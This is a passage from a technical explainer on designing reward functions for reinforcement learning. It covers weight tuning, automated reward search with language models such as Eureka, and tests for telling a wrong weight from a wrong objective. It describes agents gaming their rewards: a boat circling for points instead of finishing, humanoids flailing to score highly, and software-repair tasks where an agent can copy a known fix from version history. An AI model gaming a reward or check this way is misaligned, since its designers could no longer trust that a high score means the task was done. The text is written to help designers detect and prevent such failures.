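This reward ranks individual moments sensibly, but the agent maximises the total over all 200 steps, and the optimal policy is to keep drinking and never eat. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking there hungry but not thirsty. It then earns 10 by eating for about ten steps before thirst returns, and loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, while staying at the water and drinking earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The trip will usually earn even less than 3.7, because the agent will usually get thirsty before it reaches the food.

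Of the 30 participants, 83% made a similar remark, and only 30% mentioned that reward accumulates. One of them warned that a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that condition. That reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

These participants chose the right terms but weighted them incorrectly, so further tuning could have fixed their reward functions. Calculating the return of two or three plausible behaviours on paper would probably have been quicker.

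### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested for reward overfitting, which happens when a reward works well with the algorithm and settings the designer tuned it with but poorly with others. They let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously encouraged endless drinking, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward under each setting and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training.

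The reward rankings barely agreed from one setting to another. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, which set how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. At 0.11, two rewards picked at random have the same order in both rankings about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

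Changing the discount factor γ changes the objective, which makes that result less surprising. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the objective, so the correlation of 0.11 is stronger evidence of overfitting. But the list includes many poor rewards whose order may be mostly chance, and a low correlation across the whole list doesn't mean that the best rewards stop working.

Agents trained with one participant's reward stayed fed for an average of 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each with one algorithm, and for 107 steps with another. The difference held up when Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 more times.

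The participants' own choices showed a similar pattern. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, Booth and colleagues found 15 who had passed over a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 episodes, which is only 4 steps in every 200, so this count may overstate the problem. But some gaps were much larger. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

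For someone in the middle of a long tuning effort, this means that a failed set of weights might have worked with another algorithm.

### The boat that never finished

Sometimes the reward has only one term, so there is no second weight to adjust. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Players usually try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing.

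The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it returned just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

This reward had one term, and multiplying it by any positive number would have left circling as the highest-scoring policy. The designers could have added a bonus for finishing, but because the targets keep reappearing, the bonus would have had to exceed everything the boat could collect in the lagoon during the rest of the run. Even then, the best plan might have been to circle for as long as possible and finish at the last moment, unless discounting or a time penalty outweighed the points gained by delaying.

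DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The targets do line the route and guide players along it, but a shaping reward is supposed to supplement a reward for the goal, and here the goal had no reward of its own. OpenAI proposed using demonstrations, human feedback or experience from similar games, each of which would change the source of the objective.

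### Robots that needed new terms

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) compares four rewards for a simulated robot arm that has 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. It adds terms to the reward without changing the existing scores.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | Did not learn the task |
| The same, plus 0.25 for lifting the first brick | Learned to grasp, slowly |
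| The same, plus 0.125 for reaching the first brick | Learned to grasp much faster, but got no further |
| The same, plus scores that rise as the hand nears the first brick and as the held brick nears the second | Stacked the bricks |

Stacking earned the most points under all four rewards, so the goal was right from the start. The arm failed because random movements almost never lead to a stacked brick, and the first three rewards gave it no guidance on where to take a brick it was holding. A larger bonus for lifting would not have supplied that guidance. A failed training run therefore doesn't show that the objective is wrong, because the learner may not have found the behaviour that the objective favours.

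Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) worked on Cassie, a two-legged robot about a metre tall. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, they argue that repeated small changes and additions to a reward make it "ever-more cumbersome" and can change the robot's behaviour in unexpected ways. An engineer who retrains a good walking policy so that the robot lifts its feet higher may find that it no longer walks as well, because the new training can erase features of the old gait.

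Their alternative was to write a new reward for each round and carry the old behaviour over separately. They ran the existing policy with some random noise and recorded the states it reached, together with the action it would have chosen in each state without the noise. The noise matters because it pushes the robot off its normal stride, so the recordings also cover how to recover. They then trained a new policy to maximise

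new return − w × average squared difference from the recorded actions

The new reward can then cover only the desired change, such as smoother movement or higher steps, while the recordings preserve the rest of the behavior. Xie and colleagues started from four policies that imitated reference movements: stepping in place, walking forward, walking fast and walking backward. They refined these over several rounds and transferred the results to the physical robot without further tuning. The method still has a weight, w, which controls how far the new policy may depart from the old one, but the engineer no longer has to keep adding terms to a single reward to meet every earlier requirement.

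### The arm that tolerated almost any weights

Tuning is sometimes easy. It mostly was in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, which trained a simulated human arm with a reward made up of a completion bonus, a distance term and an optional effort penalty. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate. Very large bonuses mainly slowed training, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

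This tolerance depended on having the right terms. Without the bonus, the arm moved to the correct button but failed to press it properly. Without the distance term, it regularly pressed only one of the four buttons, and increasing the bonus weight did not help. The success rate was below 25% in both cases.

The researchers then applied these lessons to keyboard typing, using a distance term, a bonus weight of 30 and no effort penalty. The arm mistyped fewer than 10% of characters after 2 million training steps. An earlier project had needed 5 million steps and a two-stage training programme to do as well.

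The effort penalty was the exception. With three of the four measures of effort, a weight above 10 stopped the arm from completing the button task or left it able to press only the nearest button.

The difference between the arm and Ubisoft's character probably comes from how much the reward terms conflict. Moving closer to a button helps with pressing it, so the relative weights of those terms hardly matter. Saving effort conflicts with moving at all, and its weight needed care. Looking at the marker barely interfered with navigation and worked with a wide range of weights, while avoiding lava interfered a good deal, and only two of the 49 pairs of weights worked. The number of terms is therefore a poor guide to how hard a reward will be to tune, since two conflicting terms can cause more trouble than five compatible ones.

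### The cost of a run and the missing failures

How long anyone keeps tuning depends partly on how long each attempt takes. According to the arm study, a single training run for such detailed models of the body takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. At 12 hours each, a search the size of Ubisoft's largest would take one workstation nearly six months. Faster simulation can shorten training considerably. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes a simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal that ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and a controller trained in it beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%.

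The arm study notes that researchers rarely report the rewards that failed before one worked, so other designers run into the same difficulties. Even the final reward can be hard to reconstruct. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

Roy and colleagues published Ubisoft's 343 failures to show how badly weight tuning scales before they proposed an alternative. An engineer who tries forty sets of weights and gives up rarely has a reason to publish. The known cases therefore show how tuning fails, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it fails.

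## Can automated search do the tuning instead?

The best argument for more tuning is that people try very few rewards. In Booth and colleagues' study, participants averaged about four each. A program can try hundreds, and each attempt takes little time in a fast simulator. If good weights exist but cover a very small region, as they probably did at Ubisoft, a large search is much more likely to find them than an engineer tuning by hand.

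### Searching for better weights

AutoRL, a system built by robotics researchers at Google, automates weight tuning. The first version, in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), searched for a navigating robot's reward weights, then fixed the best reward and searched for the shape of the robot's neural networks. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the reward search to four simulated tasks. The terms of each standard reward stayed the same, and a program chose their weights. It trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, starting with random reward weights. Whenever an agent finished training, the program scored it on the task metric and used all the results so far to pick the next weights.

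The metrics were height for a humanoid that had to stand up and distance travelled in the other three tasks. The rival method kept the standard reward and searched over learning settings, such as the learning rate. With one learning algorithm, the reward search beat this method by 489% on the hardest task, a running humanoid. The gains on simpler tasks were small, and with a second algorithm the reward search did better on only two of the four tasks.

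AutoRL can only find behaviours that some set of weights produces. If it searched over weights with the proper signs for the coffee robot from earlier, a thousand well-trained agents would all either spill eight cups or stay parked.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed this restriction by having a language model write the whole reward as a short program. The program can contain any terms and combine them in any way, so the search can restructure the reward as well as tune it. The loop works like this:

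1. The language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 rewards independently. Some contain bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each working reward.
4. The task metric scores each agent.
5. The system keeps the reward with the best score and records how the value of each of its terms changed during training.
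6. The language model receives that reward, its score and those records, and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 400 rewards per task. The records in step 5 matter because a low score alone isn't enough to identify which term is at fault. When the language model received only the scores, average performance fell by 28.6%.

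In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first reward added a score for rotation to the distance between the fingertips and the object. Revisions made the rotation score sharper, replaced the raw distance with a bounded score that rises as the fingers get closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. These edits changed the reward's terms, not just their weights.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the learning settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards. Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the experts' rewards, and the results were better than what the experts or Eureka produced alone. They suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. That fits the hungry-and-thirsty experiment, where participants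 had the right four terms but often chose the wrong numbers.

### Do later rounds only adjust coefficients?

Many variations on this loop followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Five of the six tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, while the sixth tried one reward per round. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

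The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine of the tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- scoring the agent as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end of training
- giving the language model summarised feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Most of the other choices, including many that the researchers had proposed themselves, had small or unclear effects. After trying only 24 configurations, they also combined a few simple choices into a method that ranked above all six published methods.

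Extra rounds of search brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, even though the search is free to restructure the reward.

They cite an appendix on reward distance as further evidence, but it compares the best reward from each round with the benchmark's own reward rather than with the previous round's. On the scale it uses, 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. Eureka's rewards stayed at a distance of about 0.2 on ten robot-arm tasks. Across four methods and these ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations and rose in 10. Small changes to coefficients could produce this pattern, but so could large changes that left each new reward about as far from the benchmark's as the last one.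 Measuring the distance between successive rewards would test the explanation more directly.

Some of the flattening probably occurred simply because the published methods had already nearly solved six of the ten robot-arm tasks. In a separate test, Eureka generated 16 rewards, either all in one round or spread across several. The split made little difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on three of the harder ones. Revision therefore seems to help when there is still something to improve.

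Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R∗*, handle structure and numbers separately. A language model rewrites the structure, and the system also copies terms between rewards. To set the numbers, the language model writes several small programs that vote on which trajectory segment is better, and the system fits the reward's parameters to the results with high agreement. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* makes a similar split on the grounds that language models are weak at numerical optimisation. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, but *R∗* had no consistent lead over Eureka in the Bird's-Eye comparison.

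### Gran Turismo: experts against search

GT Sophy, an agent Sony AI trained to play the racing game Gran Turismo, has outraced top human players using a hand-written reward. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined the reward over time, and the version described in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has eight terms. They cover progress along the track, gaining or losing places, leaving the course, hitting the wall, touching another car, causing a collision, turning the wheel sharply and changing steering direction too often.

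The two collision terms suggest that the experts did more than tune weights. A single penalty for contact, however large, applies equally to a car that rams another and the car it hits. The extra term estimates which car was at fault and penalises it by the square of the difference in velocity.

The study tested whether a search could match this reward from a one-sentence instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship has no obvious metric, so the researchers instead used a vision-language model to compare pairs of trained agents from video and driving data. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on the five that best agreed with earlier comparisons, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person then commented on the round's best agent.

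The researchers ran this search ten times. They tested each final agent by starting it last in a field of 20 cars, and counted it as finishing last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the course. The limits for both were the worst figures from five GT Sophy agents. All ten agents stayed within them, and three had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. The search therefore saved a lot of design work but still relied on someone watching the agents.

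### Fitting weights to a good reward

The 200 generated rewards were very alike. All had terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and 91% had one for smooth driving. The researchers suspected that the weaker rewards mainly needed better weights, so they ran the weight-tuning test mentioned earlier. They took the final rewards from two searches that had done poorly and fitted their weights to the reward from the best search. The data were laps driven by agents saved at every tenth stage of a single training run, so the drivers ranged from beginners to fairly capable.

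Both fitted rewards correlated almost perfectly with the good one. When the researchers trained new agents on them, one agent improved. The other gained places but collided more, and it fell short of what the good reward had produced.

A correlation describes only the sampled laps, while training searches for laps that score better than any of them. In an invented example, the good reward gives 1 point per unit of progress and subtracts 3 for each second of contact. The other reward has no contact term but penalises time off the track. In the sampled laps, clumsy drivers spend two seconds off the track for every second of contact, so a weight of 1.5 on time off the track reproduces the good reward exactly on those laps.

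| Lap | Progress | Contact (s) | Off track (s) | Good reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, beginner | 10 | 4 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Sampled, average | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Sampled, better | 14 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| New, clean | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| New, barging | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The correlation on the sampled laps is 1. But the barging lap scores highest under the fitted reward, while under the good reward the clean lap scores more than three times as much as the barging lap. None of the sampled laps had a car pushing others aside while staying on the track, so the two rewards could not be distinguished from the data.

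The real Gran Turismo rewards did include collision terms, so the cause was probably subtler. For example, two rewards may define a collision differently. Contact may also take up so little of a lap that it hardly affects the correlation. Agents can also learn differently from two rewards that have the same optimal policy, as the work on reward overfitting suggests.

A low correlation is not a reliable warning either. Potential-based shaping can change the reward at every step without changing which policy is optimal. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards they outperformed, and a few that performed much better than the experts' rewards correlated negatively with them. In Gran Turismo, a reward's similarity to GT Sophy's was almost unrelated to finishing position.

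### High scores for strange behaviour

All of these searches need a way to score the trained agents, and a high score doesn't always mean good behaviour. Faust and colleagues ran their search on the standing-up task with two metrics, and neither produced a humanoid that really stood up. When the metric was the benchmark's standard return, the humanoid learned to repeatedly jump and fall. When it was height, the humanoid rose steadily to just above a kneeling position.

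Ma and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They trained one humanoid to run using the Eureka reward that scored best on the task metric, and another using a reward that Eureka revised after a person gave written comments. Most of the 20 people who watched both preferred the second, which ran a little slower but had a safer, steadier gait.

Two of the Bird's-Eye researchers checked more systematically by rating 257 video clips for completion (whether the agent did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). Some clips came from HumanoidBench, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and several flailed wildly.

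To test whether reinforcement learning was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backward and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the fault was in the reward, which multiplies scores for posture, for moving at close to 1 metre per second and for low effort. None of these requires the robot to face forward or take steps.

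The ratings have clear limits. Both raters were authors who knew the study's purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. Still, 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so small differences of opinion would hardly matter there. The scripts' scores don't depend on the raters.

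Another benchmark in the study simulates patient care. A robot that had to scratch an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Scoring agents by video

An automated search can judge the agent's behaviour directly. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, a vision-language model watches videos of the agent, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA keeps the best reward and uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward.

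They measured success with each benchmark's own test and had another model rate how well the behaviour matched the instruction, a score they call alignment. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, tabletop | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
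| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

In one humanoid task, the robot had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's robot threw the package. RDA's robot first learned to lean on it with its torso, which moved the package to the target but did not follow the instruction. The vision-language model's feedback was that the hands made only weak contact. RDA then took the reward for moving the package and multiplied it by a measure of contact that is high only when both hands are touching the package.

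This is an example of gating, which counts one term only if a condition is met. In a weighted sum, a robot that leans on the package still earns the full reward for moving it. A larger weight on hand contact might have outweighed that reward, but the designer would have had to find the right value. With the gate, moving the package without using both hands earns nothing. Alignment on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, although the robot was already succeeding every time early in the search.

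*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also uses video, and records every reward tried so that the search can return to an earlier one. One example is a four-legged robot that should trot but drags its hind legs while still earning a high reward for moving forward. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred agents trained with this method to those from earlier methods 51% to 63% of the time, so the advantage ranged from almost nothing to moderate.

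Models that judge behavior from video also make errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks, and their alignment figures come from a model, not from people. In the Bird's-Eye study, for poor policies, a model's ratings of task completion were about as close to the benchmark scores as human ratings were. For the best policies, the model's average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some failures are also hard to see on video, such as a robot pressing too hard on someone's arm.

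### Checking the metric first

Errors in the metric do more harm when the search is stronger. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a system that trains the reward-writing model on the scores its rewards achieve, so the model gets better at producing whatever scores well on the metric. The Bird's-Eye researchers expect the gap between score and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. More computing time won't reveal that gap. *R²E* (2026) lists when to stop a search as an open question.

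Automated search is worth trying when the metric is sound and the search can reach a suitable reward structure. Testing the metric usually takes much less compute than running the search, which may need dozens or hundreds of training runs. Before starting the search, a designer can score a few behaviours that nobody would accept, such as a robot hopping backward. If any of them scores well, the metric needs fixing first.

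## How can a designer tell a wrong weight from a wrong objective?

Even with a sound metric, a trained agent may misbehave because the learning algorithm missed the behaviour that the reward favours, because the weights are wrong, or because no choice of weights would work. Four tests help to separate these causes. Three need only some trajectories and arithmetic, so it makes sense to run them before the fourth, which requires more training.

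### Comparing returns

The first test compares the agent's trajectory with one the designer prefers, which a person can produce by driving the robot remotely or a programmer can script. The designer calculates the return of both trajectories under the current reward. If the preferred one scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm failed to find anything as good. If it scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault, because even a perfect learner would not reliably choose it.

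The Optimization Verification test in Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) checks whether a failure comes from the algorithm or the reward function. In one of his examples, an algorithm learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, but its landings are bumpier than a human pilot's. If the pilot's landing gets a higher return under the reward function, the algorithm needs work. Otherwise, the reward function does. The pilot's landing has to be better than the algorithm's, but it doesn't have to be optimal. Ng recommends checking many failures, since they may have different causes. If the reward function causes 95% of them, improving the algorithm can fix only about 5%.

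Some of the earlier cases are clear under this test. A stacked pair of Lego bricks scored 1 under the simplest reward, far more than the arm ever earned, so the learner had failed. The circling boat outscored human players, so the reward was wrong. At w = 2, the coffee robot gets a return of 0 for parking and −4 for B, the behaviour the engineer wants, so that reward is wrong too.

A designer without a good trajectory can edit a bad one. Knox and colleagues suggest changing it just enough to remove the undesirable behaviour, then estimating the return of each version. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

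The comparison can mislead if one run was lucky, so it is safer to average several runs from the same starting points. It can also mislead if the agent can't reproduce the preferred trajectory, for example because the person with the remote control could see round a corner and the robot can't.

The designer also needs to calculate the returns with the discount factor used in training. Knox calculates in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its value in about 23 seconds. A designer who adds up undiscounted rewards might blame the algorithm for ignoring a later penalty that hardly counted during training.

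If the algorithm is at fault, the designer can look for bugs and poor settings. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a tool that helps find faults in training programs. But adding reward to guide learning may still be the easiest remedy, as it was for the Lego arm.

### Same totals, different merit

If the reward is at fault, new weights may not fix it. Under a weighted sum, two trajectories with the same total for each term (discounted, if training discounts) have the same return at any weights, so if the designer prefers one of them, the reward leaves something out.

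Exact matches are rare, but the same reasoning applies when the worse trajectory does at least as well on every term. Take the parcel robot that passed people at full speed:

| Run | Arrival | Progress | Collisions | Energy | Return with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed past people | 1 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Slows down near people | 1 | 20 | 0 | 52 | 24.8 |

The considerate run uses slightly more energy because the robot brakes and speeds up again. No weights with the right signs can give that run the higher return, so the engineer needs to add a new term to the reward.

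The test also works on averages. The coin-tossing coffee robot matched or beat B on both averages, yet a café might well prefer B. The reward measures spills but not how they are spread across runs.

The designer can look for such pairs by holding fixed everything the reward measures and varying something else. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that counts progress but not passenger comfort, so the car can accelerate and brake harshly without penalty. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses two language models to look for missing terms. One plays a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, and they discuss what people might want and which of those things can be measured with the available data. Finding no pair does little to show that none exists, because the search depends on what someone thinks to vary.

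A new reward term isn't always the best repair, because the fault may be in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing restrictions, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a training run. One collection of software-repair tasks, SWE-Gym, exposed the correct fix in the project's version history. If the reward only checks whether the repaired program works, copying that fix earns the same reward as working it out. The designer could penalise copying, but removing the history is simpler.

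When there are many runs to check, a designer can automate some of the sorting. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort suspicious high-scoring runs into genuine reward hacking, grading mistakes, environment errors and criteria that are too loose.

### Checking whether any weights fit

Even if every pair passes the second test, the designer's preferences may still conflict with one another. The third test checks them together. Let Φ(X) be the list of term totals for trajectory X and w the list of weights. Preferring X to Y then means

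w · (Φ(X) − Φ(Y)) > 0

This is a linear inequality in the weights. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can determine whether any one set of weights satisfies a whole list of such inequalities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use one to learn rewards from preferences. They require each difference to exceed a small tolerance instead of zero and limit the overall size of the weights.

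For the coffee robot, let a be the weight on speed and b the penalty for each spill. The engineer prefers B to both A (fast, with eight spills) and C (parked):

- B over A: 4a − 4b > 10a − 8b, which simplifies to −6a + 4b > 0
- B over C: 4a − 4b > 0

Adding the two inequalities gives −2a > 0, so any weights that satisfy both must penalise speed. If the engineer requires a and b to be at least zero, no such weights exist and tuning can't find them.

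The designer has to add that requirement explicitly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' linear program allows weights of either sign, so it would accept a = −1 and b = −1.25, the weights that rewarded the robot for spilling coffee.

The engineer can check a proposed repair the same way before training. The earlier repair, which penalises only spills beyond the fourth, passes this check with a weight of 1 on speed and a penalty of 2 for each extra spill.

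The tuning loop supplies most of the data. The engineer also needs the totals for B, which they can measure by driving the robot by hand. Each rejected training run then adds an inequality in which B is better than what the robot just did. For the coffee robot, the run at w = 1 that produced A and the run at w = 2 that produced C would have been enough.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only sampled trajectories and a trained agent may find others. Suppose B had a speed of 6, so that any w between 1 and 1.5 ranked it above A and C. During training, the robot might then learn to drive off without the coffee, at a speed of 10 with no spills. This trajectory has the highest return at every positive w. Once the engineer adds it to the list, the test fails, because the reward has no term for delivering the coffee.

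When several weights still fit, a well-chosen comparison can narrow the range. If B's speed is 6, a run with a speed of 8.5 and six spills beats B when w is below 1.25 and loses when w is above it. Asking the engineer which run they prefer therefore halves the range. For each candidate pair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest difference in return across all weights that still fit. If both have the same sign, the answer is already settled, so the question is not worth asking.

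The test can also fail because one careless preference makes the whole list impossible to satisfy, so the designer should recheck the conflicting preferences before redesigning anything. The test covers only the listed reward terms. The algorithm by Abel and colleagues mentioned earlier checks whether any Markov reward would work, but it needs a complete model of the environment, which few real projects have.

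### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The feasibility test answers yes or no. For a designer who wants to know how close a reward is, or whose preferences contain mistakes, the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) measures partial agreement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q). A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

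Their example uses a car with four options:

| Option | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of success, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five pairs and differs on whether taking the risk is better than staying parked, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Lowering the return for a crash to below −90 would reverse the reward's ordering of that pair and raise TAC to 1, so a larger crash penalty is enough here.

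No weight does the same for the coffee robot. When w is below 1, the reward correctly ranks B above C but wrongly ranks it below A. When w is above 1.5, the reward correctly ranks B above A but wrongly ranks it below C, so TAC is 0 in both cases. Between 1 and 1.5, the reward ranks both pairs wrongly and TAC is −1. A TAC that stays well below 1 at every setting suggests a structural fault, although mistaken preferences can have the same effect.

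TAC counts every pair equally, so it doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. The driving reward scores 0.67 even though it ranks a one-in-ten chance of crashing above staying parked.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied trajectories, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards, because similar ones may not expose faults in how the reward treats other behaviour. In the hungry-and-thirsty world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. The trajectories in each pair should start from the same state, so that potential-based shaping changes both returns by the same amount and can't affect the score.

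### Tuning Lunar Lander with a score

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. But the study computed TAC from a ranking based on the task metric, and a real expert's ranking would be less reliable.

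In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues studied the harder task of setting weights from scratch by having another 11 practitioners tune the eight weights in Lunar Lander. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, every participant saw the new return for each trajectory and could check whether the expert's choice scored higher. Six of the 11 also saw the TAC score.

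The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and tested them on 125 landings.

| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Landings on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants with TAC also reported a lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The group without TAC had an average landing rate of 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward produced a landing nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person had succeeded as well, the group's average would have doubled.

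The assumption that the eight terms were sufficient held for landing on the pad, because agents trained on the game's default reward, which uses the same terms, landed there every time. The study therefore shows that TAC can help people find good weights when they exist. It doesn't test whether people would recognise a missing term from a score that doesn't rise. The researchers propose extending TAC to identify which terms are at fault. They also train rewards to maximise Soft-TAC, a smooth version of TAC.

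### Retraining under other conditions

The fourth test is to train again with the same reward and change one condition at a time. A new random seed shows how much of the result was luck. A new algorithm shows whether the weights work with only one algorithm, which is the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. If the same bad behaviour returns every time, the reward is the likely cause. If good behaviour appears under only some conditions, the designer should examine the algorithm before changing the weights. A failure with a new algorithm may just mean that its settings need tuning.

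Changing the discount factor, γ, changes the objective. Knox gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The first loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. Each lap is worth 1 in the first loop and 2γ in the second, so the second is better only if γ is above 0.5. Two agents with different discount factors could therefore both learn perfectly and still choose different loops. Before retraining with a new γ, the designer can recalculate the returns from the first test, which takes minutes. Knox recommends keeping the discount that defines the task separate from the one the algorithm uses for learning, and not discounting the task at all if it has a natural end.

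Consistent results can be misleading too. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, some rewards failed only with larger networks, so a larger network is worth including among the new conditions.

When a reward includes shaping, Knox suggests plotting the return during training both with and without the shaping term. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar rule for training on design tasks. If the model grade used as the reward keeps rising while a score from an expert or a separate model stays flat, the system sets the environment aside for human review.

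### Finding situations where the reward fails

A reward can pass all four tests and still fail in a situation that nobody tried. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a tool to look for such situations. They start from an idea in Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, that a hand-written reward is only evidence of what the designer wants, and should be read in light of the situations they had in mind. The process has four steps:

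1. The designer chooses weights that work in a few environments.
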